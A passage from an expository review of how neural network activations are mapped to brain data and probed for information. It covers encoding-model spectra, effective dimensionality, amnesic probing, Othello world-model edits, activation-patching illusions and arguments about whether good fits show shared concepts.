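Suppose $\kappa$ is 1 and the network has two patterns, with $p\lambda_1 = 9$ and $p\lambda_2 = 1$. Without the common factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, the errors for the two patterns are $1/100$ and $1/4$. If 80% of a neuron's variance follows the strong pattern and 20% the weak one, the total is $0.8/100 + 0.2/4 = 0.058$. If the shares are swapped, it is $0.2/100 + 0.8/4 = 0.202$, about 3.5 times as much. The network's spectrum is the same in both cases, and only its alignment with the neuron differs.

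For a single target, the reverse score on the same images follows from the same quantities, if the data are centred on zero and there is no ridge penalty:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i W_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

This gives 0.74 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. The formula does not depend on the number of images $p$. More training images reduce the forward error, even for weak patterns. With enough images, a probe can therefore recover a target that accounts for very little variance, even though the added data does not make that target more prominent.

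Canatar and colleagues tested their formula on 516 layers from 32 vision networks, using recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. The errors it predicted closely matched those of actual regressions, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2.

Training improved predictions in V2, V4 and IT mainly by improving the alignment, but it made little difference in V1. Another analysis combined the spectrum of each network's first layer with the alignment of its last layer, and vice versa. For IT, the last layer's alignment gave lower errors. For V1, the alignment made little difference, and the first layer's spectrum gave lower errors. An early layer may therefore predict V1 better than a late one because its variance is distributed more suitably, not because its patterns match V1 more closely.

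Networks with the same total error can also go wrong in different ways. If $e_i = W_iE_i(p)$ is the error from pattern $i$, Canatar and colleagues split the total into a radius and a dimension:

$$R_{em} = \sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}, \qquad D_{em} = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}, \qquad E_g = R_{em}\sqrt{D_{em}}.$$

An error of 0.5 that comes from a single pattern has a radius of 0.5 and a dimension of 1. The same error spread evenly over 25 patterns has a radius of 0.1 and a dimension of 25. Canatar and colleagues found that networks with similar brain scores had widely varying combinations of radius and dimension. Training usually reduced the radius and increased the dimension, so the remaining errors were smaller but spread over more patterns.

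### Effective dimensionality

The spectrum also determines a layer's effective dimensionality, which measures over how many directions its variance is spread. The usual measure, called the participation ratio, starts from the share $s_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ of the variance that lies along each direction:

$$ED = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

For ten uncorrelated units with equal variance, each unit's share of the variance is 0.1 and the effective dimensionality is 10. If we multiply one unit's activations by 3, its share rises to 1/2 and the others fall to 1/18 each. The effective dimensionality falls to 3.6, although there are still ten units. Effective dimensionality also helps explain why untrained networks did so well on simple pictures. On dSprites, the untrained DINOv3 had an effective dimensionality of 1.9, so a few properties of the picture could account for most of the variance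 in its activations.

Elmoznino and Bonner found that networks with more effective dimensions sometimes predict brain responses better. Canatar and colleagues point out that dimensionality alone cannot explain a brain score, because dimensionality depends only on the spectrum and prediction also depends on alignment. Adding dimensions unrelated to the brain would raise a network's effective dimensionality without making it more similar to the brain.

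More dimensions can also lower reverse predictivity, because there is then more to predict from the target. In a summary of a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reports that larger networks, and networks optimised for a single task, had higher forward but lower reverse predictivity. Likewise, on the drawn scenes, forward $R^2$ rose from 0.86 for the smallest version of DINOv3 to 0.91 for the largest, while reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The talk also reports that training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved both scores, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

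Kostousov and colleagues tested the role of the spectrum by changing it during training. They trained versions of a ResNet-50 without labels, adding a penalty that controlled how quickly the variance in one layer fell from its largest direction to its smaller ones. They compared each version with macaque IT, using recordings from 168 sites and 3,200 images. The versions with the steepest fall had lower effective dimensionality, and the average reverse predictivity of their units was 29%, compared with 12% without the penalty.

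Kostousov and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of forward predictivity as modest, but it seems to have been larger than that. With the penalty, the harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores rose from about 20% to 31%. A mean of 31% and a reverse score of 29% imply a forward score of about 33%, while the same calculation for the network without the penalty gives a forward score above 40%. This drop makes the rise in reverse predictivity less convincing, because some of the rise may have come from removing variation, which leaves less for the brain to predict, rather than from adding anything that resembles the brain.

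The particular dimensions a network has may matter more than their number. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 vision models and identified dimensions that recur in many of them. Models with more of these shared dimensions tended to predict macaque IT better (the correlation was 0.74). This is evidence for common structure, since networks with different architectures, training data and objectives developed dimensions that also help predict brain activity. But that structure may partly reflect properties of the images that almost any good vision system would pick up.

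### Whether the scores only reflect regression

*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, an opinion piece by Schaeffer and colleagues, draws a harsher conclusion from the link between scores and spectra. It argues that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a model of the brain good, and instead adopted predictivity as a stand-in and optimised for it. By Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The piece also argues that linear regression has its own biases, so selecting networks by regression score mostly rediscovers those biases.

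Their example comes from research on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. The networks that best predicted the recorded neurons did not match key properties of the actual circuit. This shows that the highest score does not guarantee the right mechanism. Han and colleagues found the same problem when they used a known network in place of the brain, where ridge regression sometimes gave the wrong architecture the highest score. The grid cell example does not show how often this happens, or whether scores carry any information about the brain beyond the biases of regression.

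*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) provides some evidence on that last point. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues examined which parts of the brain's response a network predicts, using scans of eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs several times as part of NSD. For each visual area, they split the repeated responses into two halves and predicted one half from the other. This identified recurring patterns across voxels and gave each pattern $u_j$ a weight $\omega_j$ for how consistently it recurred. On average, three patterns accounted for 89% of the total weight.

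They then predicted the same area from another person's scans or from a network. The predictions can vary only along certain directions, which form the columns of a matrix $Q$. The coverage of pattern $j$ is

$$\lVert Q^\top u_j \rVert^2,$$

which is 1 if the predictions can contain the whole pattern and 0 if they contain none of it. A recovery profile gives the weighted average of this coverage for the most reliable pattern, the two most reliable, and so on. If three patterns have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and coverages of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average over all three is 0.75. For predictions from other people's brains, the average was 0.96 for the most reliable pattern and 0.87 over the ten most reliable.

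Nakamura and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of four vision networks. In 29 pairs with the same architecture, the two versions predicted a brain area with correlations that differed by no more than 0.01, so they would effectively tie on a brain score. But in 23 of these pairs, the two versions' profiles differed more than those of 90% of equally accurate pairs of human brains. The trained network had better coverage in 21 of the 23.

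These results partly support Schaeffer and colleagues, since networks with equal scores differed greatly in what they predicted. But they also count against their stronger claim that regression mainly reflects the method's own biases. Recovery profiles also come from linear regressions, and they distinguished trained networks from untrained ones, usually placing the trained network closer to other human brains. The fits contained information about the brain that was lost when researchers reduced them to a single number. The same was true of the fits of Canatar and colleagues, which showed that training improved alignment with higher visual areas.

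The test has some weaknesses. Nakamura and colleagues used one regression to measure accuracy and another, limited to a few directions, to obtain the profiles. Some of the gap could therefore arise because trained networks' variance is easier to capture with few directions, although the gap remained when they fixed the number in advance. Coverage measures whether the predictions can vary along a pattern, not how accurately they do so on new images. The study covered only areas V1 to V4, so the same may not hold in the higher areas that respond to objects and categories.

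## Whether the network uses what the mapping reads

A probe's score cannot show whether the network uses a property, because activations affect the output only through later weights, which the probe does not test. If the effects of those weights cancel out along some direction, a probe can still read information along it, but that information does not affect the output. To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and observe how the output responds.

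*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how work on probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations. Researchers then began to test whether networks needed that information.

### Decodable properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks in which a particular property was useless. The networks judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgment.

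The researchers then trained a probe, a small neural network with 200 hidden units, to tell past from present tense in other sentences. With one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had instead trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. Results were similar when the probe had to tell whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the verbs and nouns that carried the property differed between its training and test sentences.

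Much of the information came from word embeddings trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings and trained on the full dataset, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Even then, removing all variation in tense from the training data made almost no difference.

If tense never varies in the training data, training also does nothing to make the network discard it. A second experiment with artificial strings of letters avoids this problem. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Its presence varied but was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less information about the letter and did the task equally well. Since even random layers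 pass on much of their input, irrelevant information probably survives unless a network lacks the capacity to keep it.

### Erasing a property

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property by removing that property from its activations. If the network's performance then drops more than it would after another change of the same size, the network probably relied on the removed information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing* and applied it to BERT.

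To remove a single direction, let $w$ be a probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The new activations are

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w = (I - ww^\top)\,h,$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. For example, if $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $w \cdot h = 2.6$ and $h' = (1.44, -1.08)$. The probe's weighted sum is now $0.6 \times 1.44 - 0.8 \times 1.08 = 0$, as it would be for any other input, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart.

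After one probe's directions are removed, a new probe might still find the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes its directions too, and repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. A probe for 12 parts of speech has one weight vector per label, so each round removes 12 directions. Erasing part of speech took 22 rounds, which removed 264 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's last layer.

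Removing that many dimensions could harm any network, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They measured how often BERT still gave the correct word at each position, which it did about 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Correct words after erasure (%) | Correct words after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
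| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase in 85% of cases, but erasing that information did no harm. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech caused far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was not significantly correlated with the damage from erasing them. We can learn little from the result for grammatical dependencies, because hardly any of the layer remained after either the targeted or the random removal.

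Erasure can also remove information that merely correlates with the property. To check, Elazar and colleagues added the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output step. Accuracy rose to 97% for the 12 parts of speech, so the missing labels were enough to account for the damage, but it reached only 74% for dependencies.

In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, BERT was right 57% of the time. Erasing part-of-speech information reduced this to 33%, while random removal reduced it to 55%. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. With the word hidden, erasing phrase boundaries reduced accuracy slightly more than random removal did, and the effect was larger in some middle layers. The harmless erasure in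 the table therefore shows only that BERT did not need phrase boundaries at its last layer when the input included the word.

Iterative projection removes only what a linear probe can find. When the researchers erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. The later layers had recovered most of that information from what the linear erasure left behind.

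### A network that tracks an Othello board

The strongest positive evidence comes from a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board.

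For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from a list of the squares already played, without being given the rules or shown a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorising games cannot explain this, because when the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was only 0.02%.

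They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table shows the error rates at the best layer for each combination.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its success on the trained network was mostly due to the network's training. By the standards of the earlier sections, the board was both learned and decodable, but decoding it required a nonlinear probe.

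To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose one square, such as a white disc to be turned black, and adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps until the probe reported the new board $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the board $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit in each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also use activations that the edit had not changed.

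If the network uses the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on $B'$. Across 1,000 test positions, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, the average was 2.68 errors measured against the new board. On 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for these boards.

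A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe is enough when the labels are "mine" and "yours" (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023).

The earlier linear probe failed because a disc's colour depends on a product. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ if it is black's turn and $-1$ if it is white's. The disc is black exactly when $mt = 1$, and, as with $x_1x_2$, no linear map can compute this product from its two factors. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed all the colours would be right about 76% of the time, since slightly more than half of the squares are empty on average. The linear probe for black and white reached 75%. The hidden layer in the first study's better probe probably computed the product.

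Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board by simple addition. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations in every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the more complicated edit. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors.

One of their controls is weaker than it looks. They report that linear probes on an untrained network were at most 37% accurate, but always guessing each square's most likely state would be right 62% of the time, so those probes must have been badly fitted. The first study's comparison with an untrained network is more reliable.

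The network also seems to combine the board with at least one other method. If it always worked out the board first, the correct board should be decodable at an earlier layer than the correct moves, but from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared first. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may suffice. Editing the board still worked in the second half of games, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, which suggests the network uses the board then too.

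Othello is an unusually easy case because the researchers knew exactly which facts determined the correct output, so they could calculate how every edit should change it. For a concept such as honesty in a language model, researchers have no comparable set of correct outputs to check edits against.

### When the information is in several places

Many researchers remove only the direction that a single probe found, which is faster than iterative projection. They conclude that the network needed the property if its accuracy falls, and that it did not if accuracy stays the same. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows, because the property usually remains in the activations after that direction is removed.

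Suppose a property $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and a layer stores it twice, so that its activations are $(y, y)$. If a probe reads only the first activation, removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. That probe then fails, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second activation. The network's accuracy collapses if it also reads only the first activation but doesn't change if it reads the second, even though $y$ is still available to it in both cases.

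The example relies on the probe ignoring one of two identical copies, but small differences between the copies would lead the probe to do this. If the second copy is $y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best linear predictor uses only the first copy, because it equals $y$ exactly. After the first copy is removed, the sign of the second still gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

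Jiang trained five kinds of network, each with four layers of 128 units, on three tasks that required keeping track of something along a sequence: whether the number of ones so far was odd (parity), the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects, and how deeply brackets were nested. Jiang trained each kind of network four times on each task, for a total of 60 runs. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the same layer. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original probe's.

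On parity and rearrangements, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would usually suggest that they did not use the information. Jiang then used iterative projection to remove up to 100 directions. In nine of the ten combinations of network and task, this eliminated between 78% and 98% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%.

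This reverses the usual reading of the small drops, but by Jiang's own standard, not all of these results test whether a network needs the property. In one kind of recurrent network trained on parity, a new probe was still right 86% of the time after 100 removals, although the network had lost almost all of its accuracy above chance. The results are clearest where the accuracy of new probes fell nearly to chance. For Mamba-2, an alternative to the transformer, this happened on parity after an average of 66 removals, and the network lost 97% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions did not lower its accuracy.

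In one run, the original Mamba network still solved the task after 23 removals had reduced a new probe to 51% accuracy on parity, where chance is 50%. The network presumably stored parity in a form that no linear probe could read.

On the bracket task, removing 100 of a layer's 128 directions seriously damaged performance even when the directions were random, so Jiang compared the networks after removing 32. The transformer lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy when the removed directions came from probes, and 4% when they were random.

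A large drop from removing one direction is still evidence of use. It shows that later layers depend on something along that direction, though not that the network needs the property. A drop close to zero shows very little unless a new probe also fails. This check requires training only one more probe.

### Edits that activate an unused pathway

An edit can also change the output in the expected way without touching anything the network normally uses. This can happen in activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, in which researchers run a network on one input and insert activations from another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activations from that run and insert them when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in".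 If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

To test a single direction $v$ of length 1, researchers replace only the part of the activations that lies along it. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for the two inputs, the patched activations are

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Suppose a component has two activations. The first is $+1$ for input A and $-1$ for input B, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the output, but it is 0 for both inputs, so it normally does nothing. The component therefore plays no part in how the network tells A from B. Now patch along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

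$$h_B' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The patch has raised the second activation from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if B were A. The first activation differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the patch used that difference to change the second, which is normally inactive. Replacing either activation alone, or both, would have left the output unchanged, because the later layers would still have received a 0.

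This mistake is especially likely when researchers choose the direction by its effect on the output. Distributed alignment search, a method that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes as using gradient descent to find such mappings efficiently, chooses directions this way. Makelov and colleagues used it on a language model that had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names in a layer that earlier work had shown contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in tests of factual recall, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that does not store it.

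They also used the search successfully in the main stream of activations that runs through the whole model, where it found a direction for the order of the names that further experiments confirmed. They conclude that patching needs supporting evidence about how the direction fits into the rest of the computation.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the examples found in practice to how those examples were trained and evaluated. Part of the disagreement is about how to interpret a component with no overall effect, which might contain two directions that both carry the property and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that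 this is possible but consider it implausible that it would happen in as many layers as their results suggest.

The Othello edits are less open to this objection. The probes learned to predict the board without information about the network's output, so nobody selected their directions for their effect on moves. The edits also had to produce the right set of legal moves for many squares and boards, which would be hard to achieve through an unrelated pathway.

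### Flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm

Interchange interventions can also test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. Consider a task with two pairs of symbols, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, researchers need an alignment map $\phi$, which rewrites a layer's activations so that separate parts of the result stand for the algorithm's intermediate values. They then intervene in three steps:

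$$h \;\to\; \phi(h) \;\to\; \text{replace one part} \;\to\; \phi^{-1}.$$

The replacement comes from another input, and the inverse $\phi^{-1}$ converts the result back into activations. If the replaced part stands for "the first pair matches", the network's output should change as the algorithm's would after the same replacement. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions in which the two outputs match.

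Most researchers restrict $\phi$ to linear maps, usually rotations, although the theory behind the method does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network perfectly matches any algorithm for its task.

The result depends mainly on two assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations in each layer, and the rest of the network must be able to produce every possible output from activations in that layer. The definition of a match also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers when nobody intervenes.

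Under these assumptions, an unlimited map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each input has its own activations, so the map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's intermediate values. After one of these values is replaced, the map can compute the algorithm's new answer and return activations that make the network give that answer. The second assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The network only has to encode the input and produce an output from the activations it is given.

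Experiments show that the problem also arises with maps that researchers can train. On the task with two pairs of symbols, earlier work had found that a network's first layer was the easiest to match with the algorithm. That pattern disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used more powerful maps. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, they reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised language models from the Pythia family, which cannot do the task. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do it either.

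The expressiveness of the mapping therefore matters for causal tests as much as for probes. An alignment map that is too powerful can carry out the algorithm itself, much as control tasks showed that an overly powerful probe can learn the labels itself. The theorem does not apply to linear maps, but using one assumes that the network stores the relevant values linearly. If it does not, a linear map may miss an algorithm that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

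A result from the same study suggests a partial answer. As Pythia models trained, progressively simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. Trained models could be distinguished from random ones by how complex a map had to be to reach that accuracy, though not by the accuracy of a flexible map alone. The argument over probes led to a similar conclusion, that how easily information can be extracted can be informative even when its presence is not. Pimentel, who had argued for using the strongest possible probes, also co-wrote this study.

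Even with a suitable map, a successful intervention need not identify a single explanation. In Othello, for example, editing the network's representation of the board changed its moves even late in the game, when it often seemed to have found them some other way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that large networks often contain several mechanisms, each enough to produce the same behaviour. Restricting the explanations that researchers consider does not solve this problem, and the paper recommends more targeted interventions instead.

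### Language models trained to predict the brain badly

Encoding models raise the same question of whether a language model needs the information that lets its activations predict brain responses. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* tries to answer this by removing that information. Merlin and Toneva started with three trained models: BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters. They used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme.

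The researchers attached a linear map to each model and trained the map to predict the scans. The correction signals from this training passed back into the model with their sign reversed, so the model changed in ways that made the scans harder to predict. At the same time, the model continued training on the text the participants had read, to preserve its ability to predict words.

This procedure might damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain. As a control, Merlin and Toneva gave the same models the same training, but with the scans in shuffled order, which broke the link between the text and the brain responses. They compared a pair of models only if the one trained on the correctly ordered scans had become significantly worse at predicting brain responses but predicted words about as well as its control.

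The models that predicted the brain badly did worse on more than 200 language tasks. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it just missed significance for the *Harry Potter* scans and was inconsistent for the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the brain-related information. Models trained to predict the brain better outperformed the controls in every setting, but did not always beat the original models.

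All of those tasks are probing tasks. For each one, the researchers trained a classifier to read a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. The lower scores show that these properties became harder to decode, but they do not show that the model had used the properties, or the information that predicts brain activity, to produce its output.

The study did measure how well the models predicted words, which is their own task, and it deliberately kept the two groups about equal on that measure. So the models lost much of their ability to predict the brain without a detectable loss in word prediction. This does not prove that the original models made no use of the information, because the extra training could have helped them find other ways to predict words. The comparison also used only held-out parts of the text from the brain scans, so it could have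 missed a small loss.

The results support a connection between brain predictivity and linguistic information. The shuffled control rules out general damage from the extra training, but shuffled scans contain little that a model could learn to hide, so the control model's activations may have changed less for that reason alone. A more direct test of use would leave a model's weights unchanged, erase the directions in its activations that predict brain activity, and check whether this harms its word predictions more than erasing the same number of random directions does.

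## From a successful mapping to a shared concept

Editing activations can show that a network uses some information, but not that it draws the same distinctions as a person. Researchers often take that further step because the network's activations predict brain activity well. Guest and Martin (2023) object to the logic, which runs roughly as follows:

- If a model does what the brain does, it predicts brain activity.
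- This model predicts brain activity.
- Therefore, this model does what the brain does.

The conclusion does not follow. Drawing it is a mistake called affirming the consequent, like inferring rain from a wet street when a pipe may have burst. Guest and Martin add that cognitive scientists already accept multiple realizability, the idea that different mechanisms can perform the same function. For example, long multiplication and a pocket calculator give the same answers but work differently.

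A system can predict the brain while working quite differently from it. On shuffled splits, the adjacency model predicted responses to sentences better than GPT2-XL did, although it contained no words. So we can't repair the argument by assuming that anything that predicts the brain does what the brain does.

Guest and Martin want researchers to work in the opposite order, first stating which mechanism they think produces a phenomenon, then building a model that has this mechanism, and only then checking whether the model predicts the data. They distrust similarities that researchers point out afterwards, because many of these are too generic to be useful. They also distrust appeals to biological plausibility, because nobody has established what the biological mechanism is.

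### How much a fit counts as evidence

A fit can still be evidence without being proof. Let $S$ be the claim that a network and the brain share a distinction, and let $F$ be a good fit. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(S \mid F)}{P(\text{not } S \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid S)}{P(F \mid \text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is large only if, without a shared distinction, rival explanations would be unlikely to produce a good fit. The table gives invented numbers for three tests. The first uses ordinary held-out data, the second also accounts for simple features, and the third accounts for simple features on new kinds of cases.

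| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance of passing the ordinary test | Simple features accounted for | New kinds of cases as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared distinction | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A simple correlated feature | 40% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A different distinction that usually agrees | 24% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Nothing relevant in common | 16% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If there is no shared distinction, the chance of passing the ordinary test is

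$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.9 + 0.24 \times 0.8 + 0.16 \times 0.05}{0.80} = 0.70.$$

The likelihood ratio is $0.9/0.70$, or about 1.3, so a pass raises the probability of a shared distinction only from 20% to 24%. Passing the second test instead would raise it to 40% (a ratio of 2.7), and passing the third instead would raise it to 66% (a ratio of 7.8).

Failing the ordinary test would be more informative than passing it, because failure would lower the probability from 20% to about 8%. Arguing from a failed prediction is also logically sound, although noisy data can make a good model fail.

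This reply does not fully answer Guest and Martin's objection. The calculation treats any explanation missing from the table as impossible, so its result depends on which rival explanations the table includes. Researchers therefore have to say which mechanisms could have produced the fit, and this is close to what Guest and Martin asked for.

### Experiments that vary one feature

Bowers and colleagues (2022) made a related criticism of work on vision. Researchers had called deep networks the best models of human vision because the networks classify photographs accurately, make errors similar to people's, and predict brain responses better than other models. Bowers and colleagues object that many features vary together in the images used to get these results, so nobody can tell which feature is responsible. In photographs, an object's texture usually goes with its shape, so a network that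 recognises objects by texture could predict activity in a brain area that responds to shape. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that test a specific hypothesis by changing one feature and holding the others fixed.

In a published reply, Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. On this view, a failed experiment counts against one combination of architecture, training task and training images, and researchers can change one of these and try again. DiCarlo and colleagues complained that the critics had offered no better model. They proposed adding new comparisons with people to Brain-Score, a public platform that scores networks on many sets of brain and behavioural data.

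Both replies are reasonable, but each has a weakness. If there might always be an untested network that would pass, no experiment can refute network models in general, so the first reply persuades only if researchers later produce networks that do pass. The weakness of the second is that an average can hide the most informative result. A network that scores 0.9 on nine ordinary tests and 0.1 on one controlled experiment averages 0.82, even if that experiment is the only one that separates shape from texture.

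### A shared objective or shared data

A match that survives such tests could still have several explanations. The network and the brain may have learned to do the same task, such as predicting the next word, or they may have learned from similar data. Or the world may be structured so that any good learner ends up with the same distinctions. This last explanation would be the most encouraging for anyone who hopes to find human concepts in networks, because the agreement should then extend beyond the data the two shared.

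Antonello and Huth found a link between next-word prediction and brain scores but warned against explaining it by a shared objective. In *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?* (2022), they proposed that a model has to discover general features of language to predict text well. Such features are useful for many purposes, so they may also fit a brain that does something other than predict words.

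Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, tested this idea by comparing the layers within each of six language models and three speech models. The brain data were scans of three people who each heard about 20 hours of podcast stories, and electrode recordings from nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast. For every layer, they measured its intrinsic dimension, how well it predicted the brain data, and how well a linear map from it predicted the next word.

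Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the activations can vary around a typical point. Unlike the effective dimensionality of the earlier sections, it allows for curves. The handrail of a spiral staircase winds through three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single number is enough to specify any position along it.

The last layer of each language model predicted the next word best, but a layer 40–70% of the way through predicted brain activity best. A layer's intrinsic dimension correlated at 0.88 with how well it predicted brain scans and at 0.83 with how well it predicted electrode recordings. For errors in next-word prediction, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.31. Probes for higher-level properties of sentences also did best near the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models resemble the brain because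 both build abstract features of meaning.

High intrinsic dimension alone did not produce a good fit. Cheng and colleagues gave each word a random vector and expanded the vectors into random features with a higher intrinsic dimension than any model layer. These features predicted brain scans with a correlation of about 0.04, while the best layers exceeded 0.1. In another experiment, training one layer of a speech model to predict brain scans increased both its intrinsic dimension and how much meaning probes could extract from it.

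Comparing layers does not rule out the training objective as the source of the features shared with the brain. The middle layers match the brain best and are not specialised for producing the output, but next-word prediction still shaped them, because correction signals from that task pass through the whole network during training. The speech models are some evidence that other objectives work too, since they learned to fill in masked sound or to transcribe speech and also predicted brain activity. However, intrinsic dimension explained much less about their layers, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.29. It is also unclear how abstract the shared features are. Cheng and colleagues say that intrinsic dimension does not identify the features behind it, and they cite evidence that word meanings play a special role.

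Qu, Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Brain Score Tracks Shared Properties of Languages*, trained language models on natural languages from many families, and others on the human genome, Python code and nested parentheses. The models trained on natural languages had very similar brain scores. The others also scored reasonably well, in some cases almost as well. Brain scores therefore seem to reflect more than what a model learned from language.

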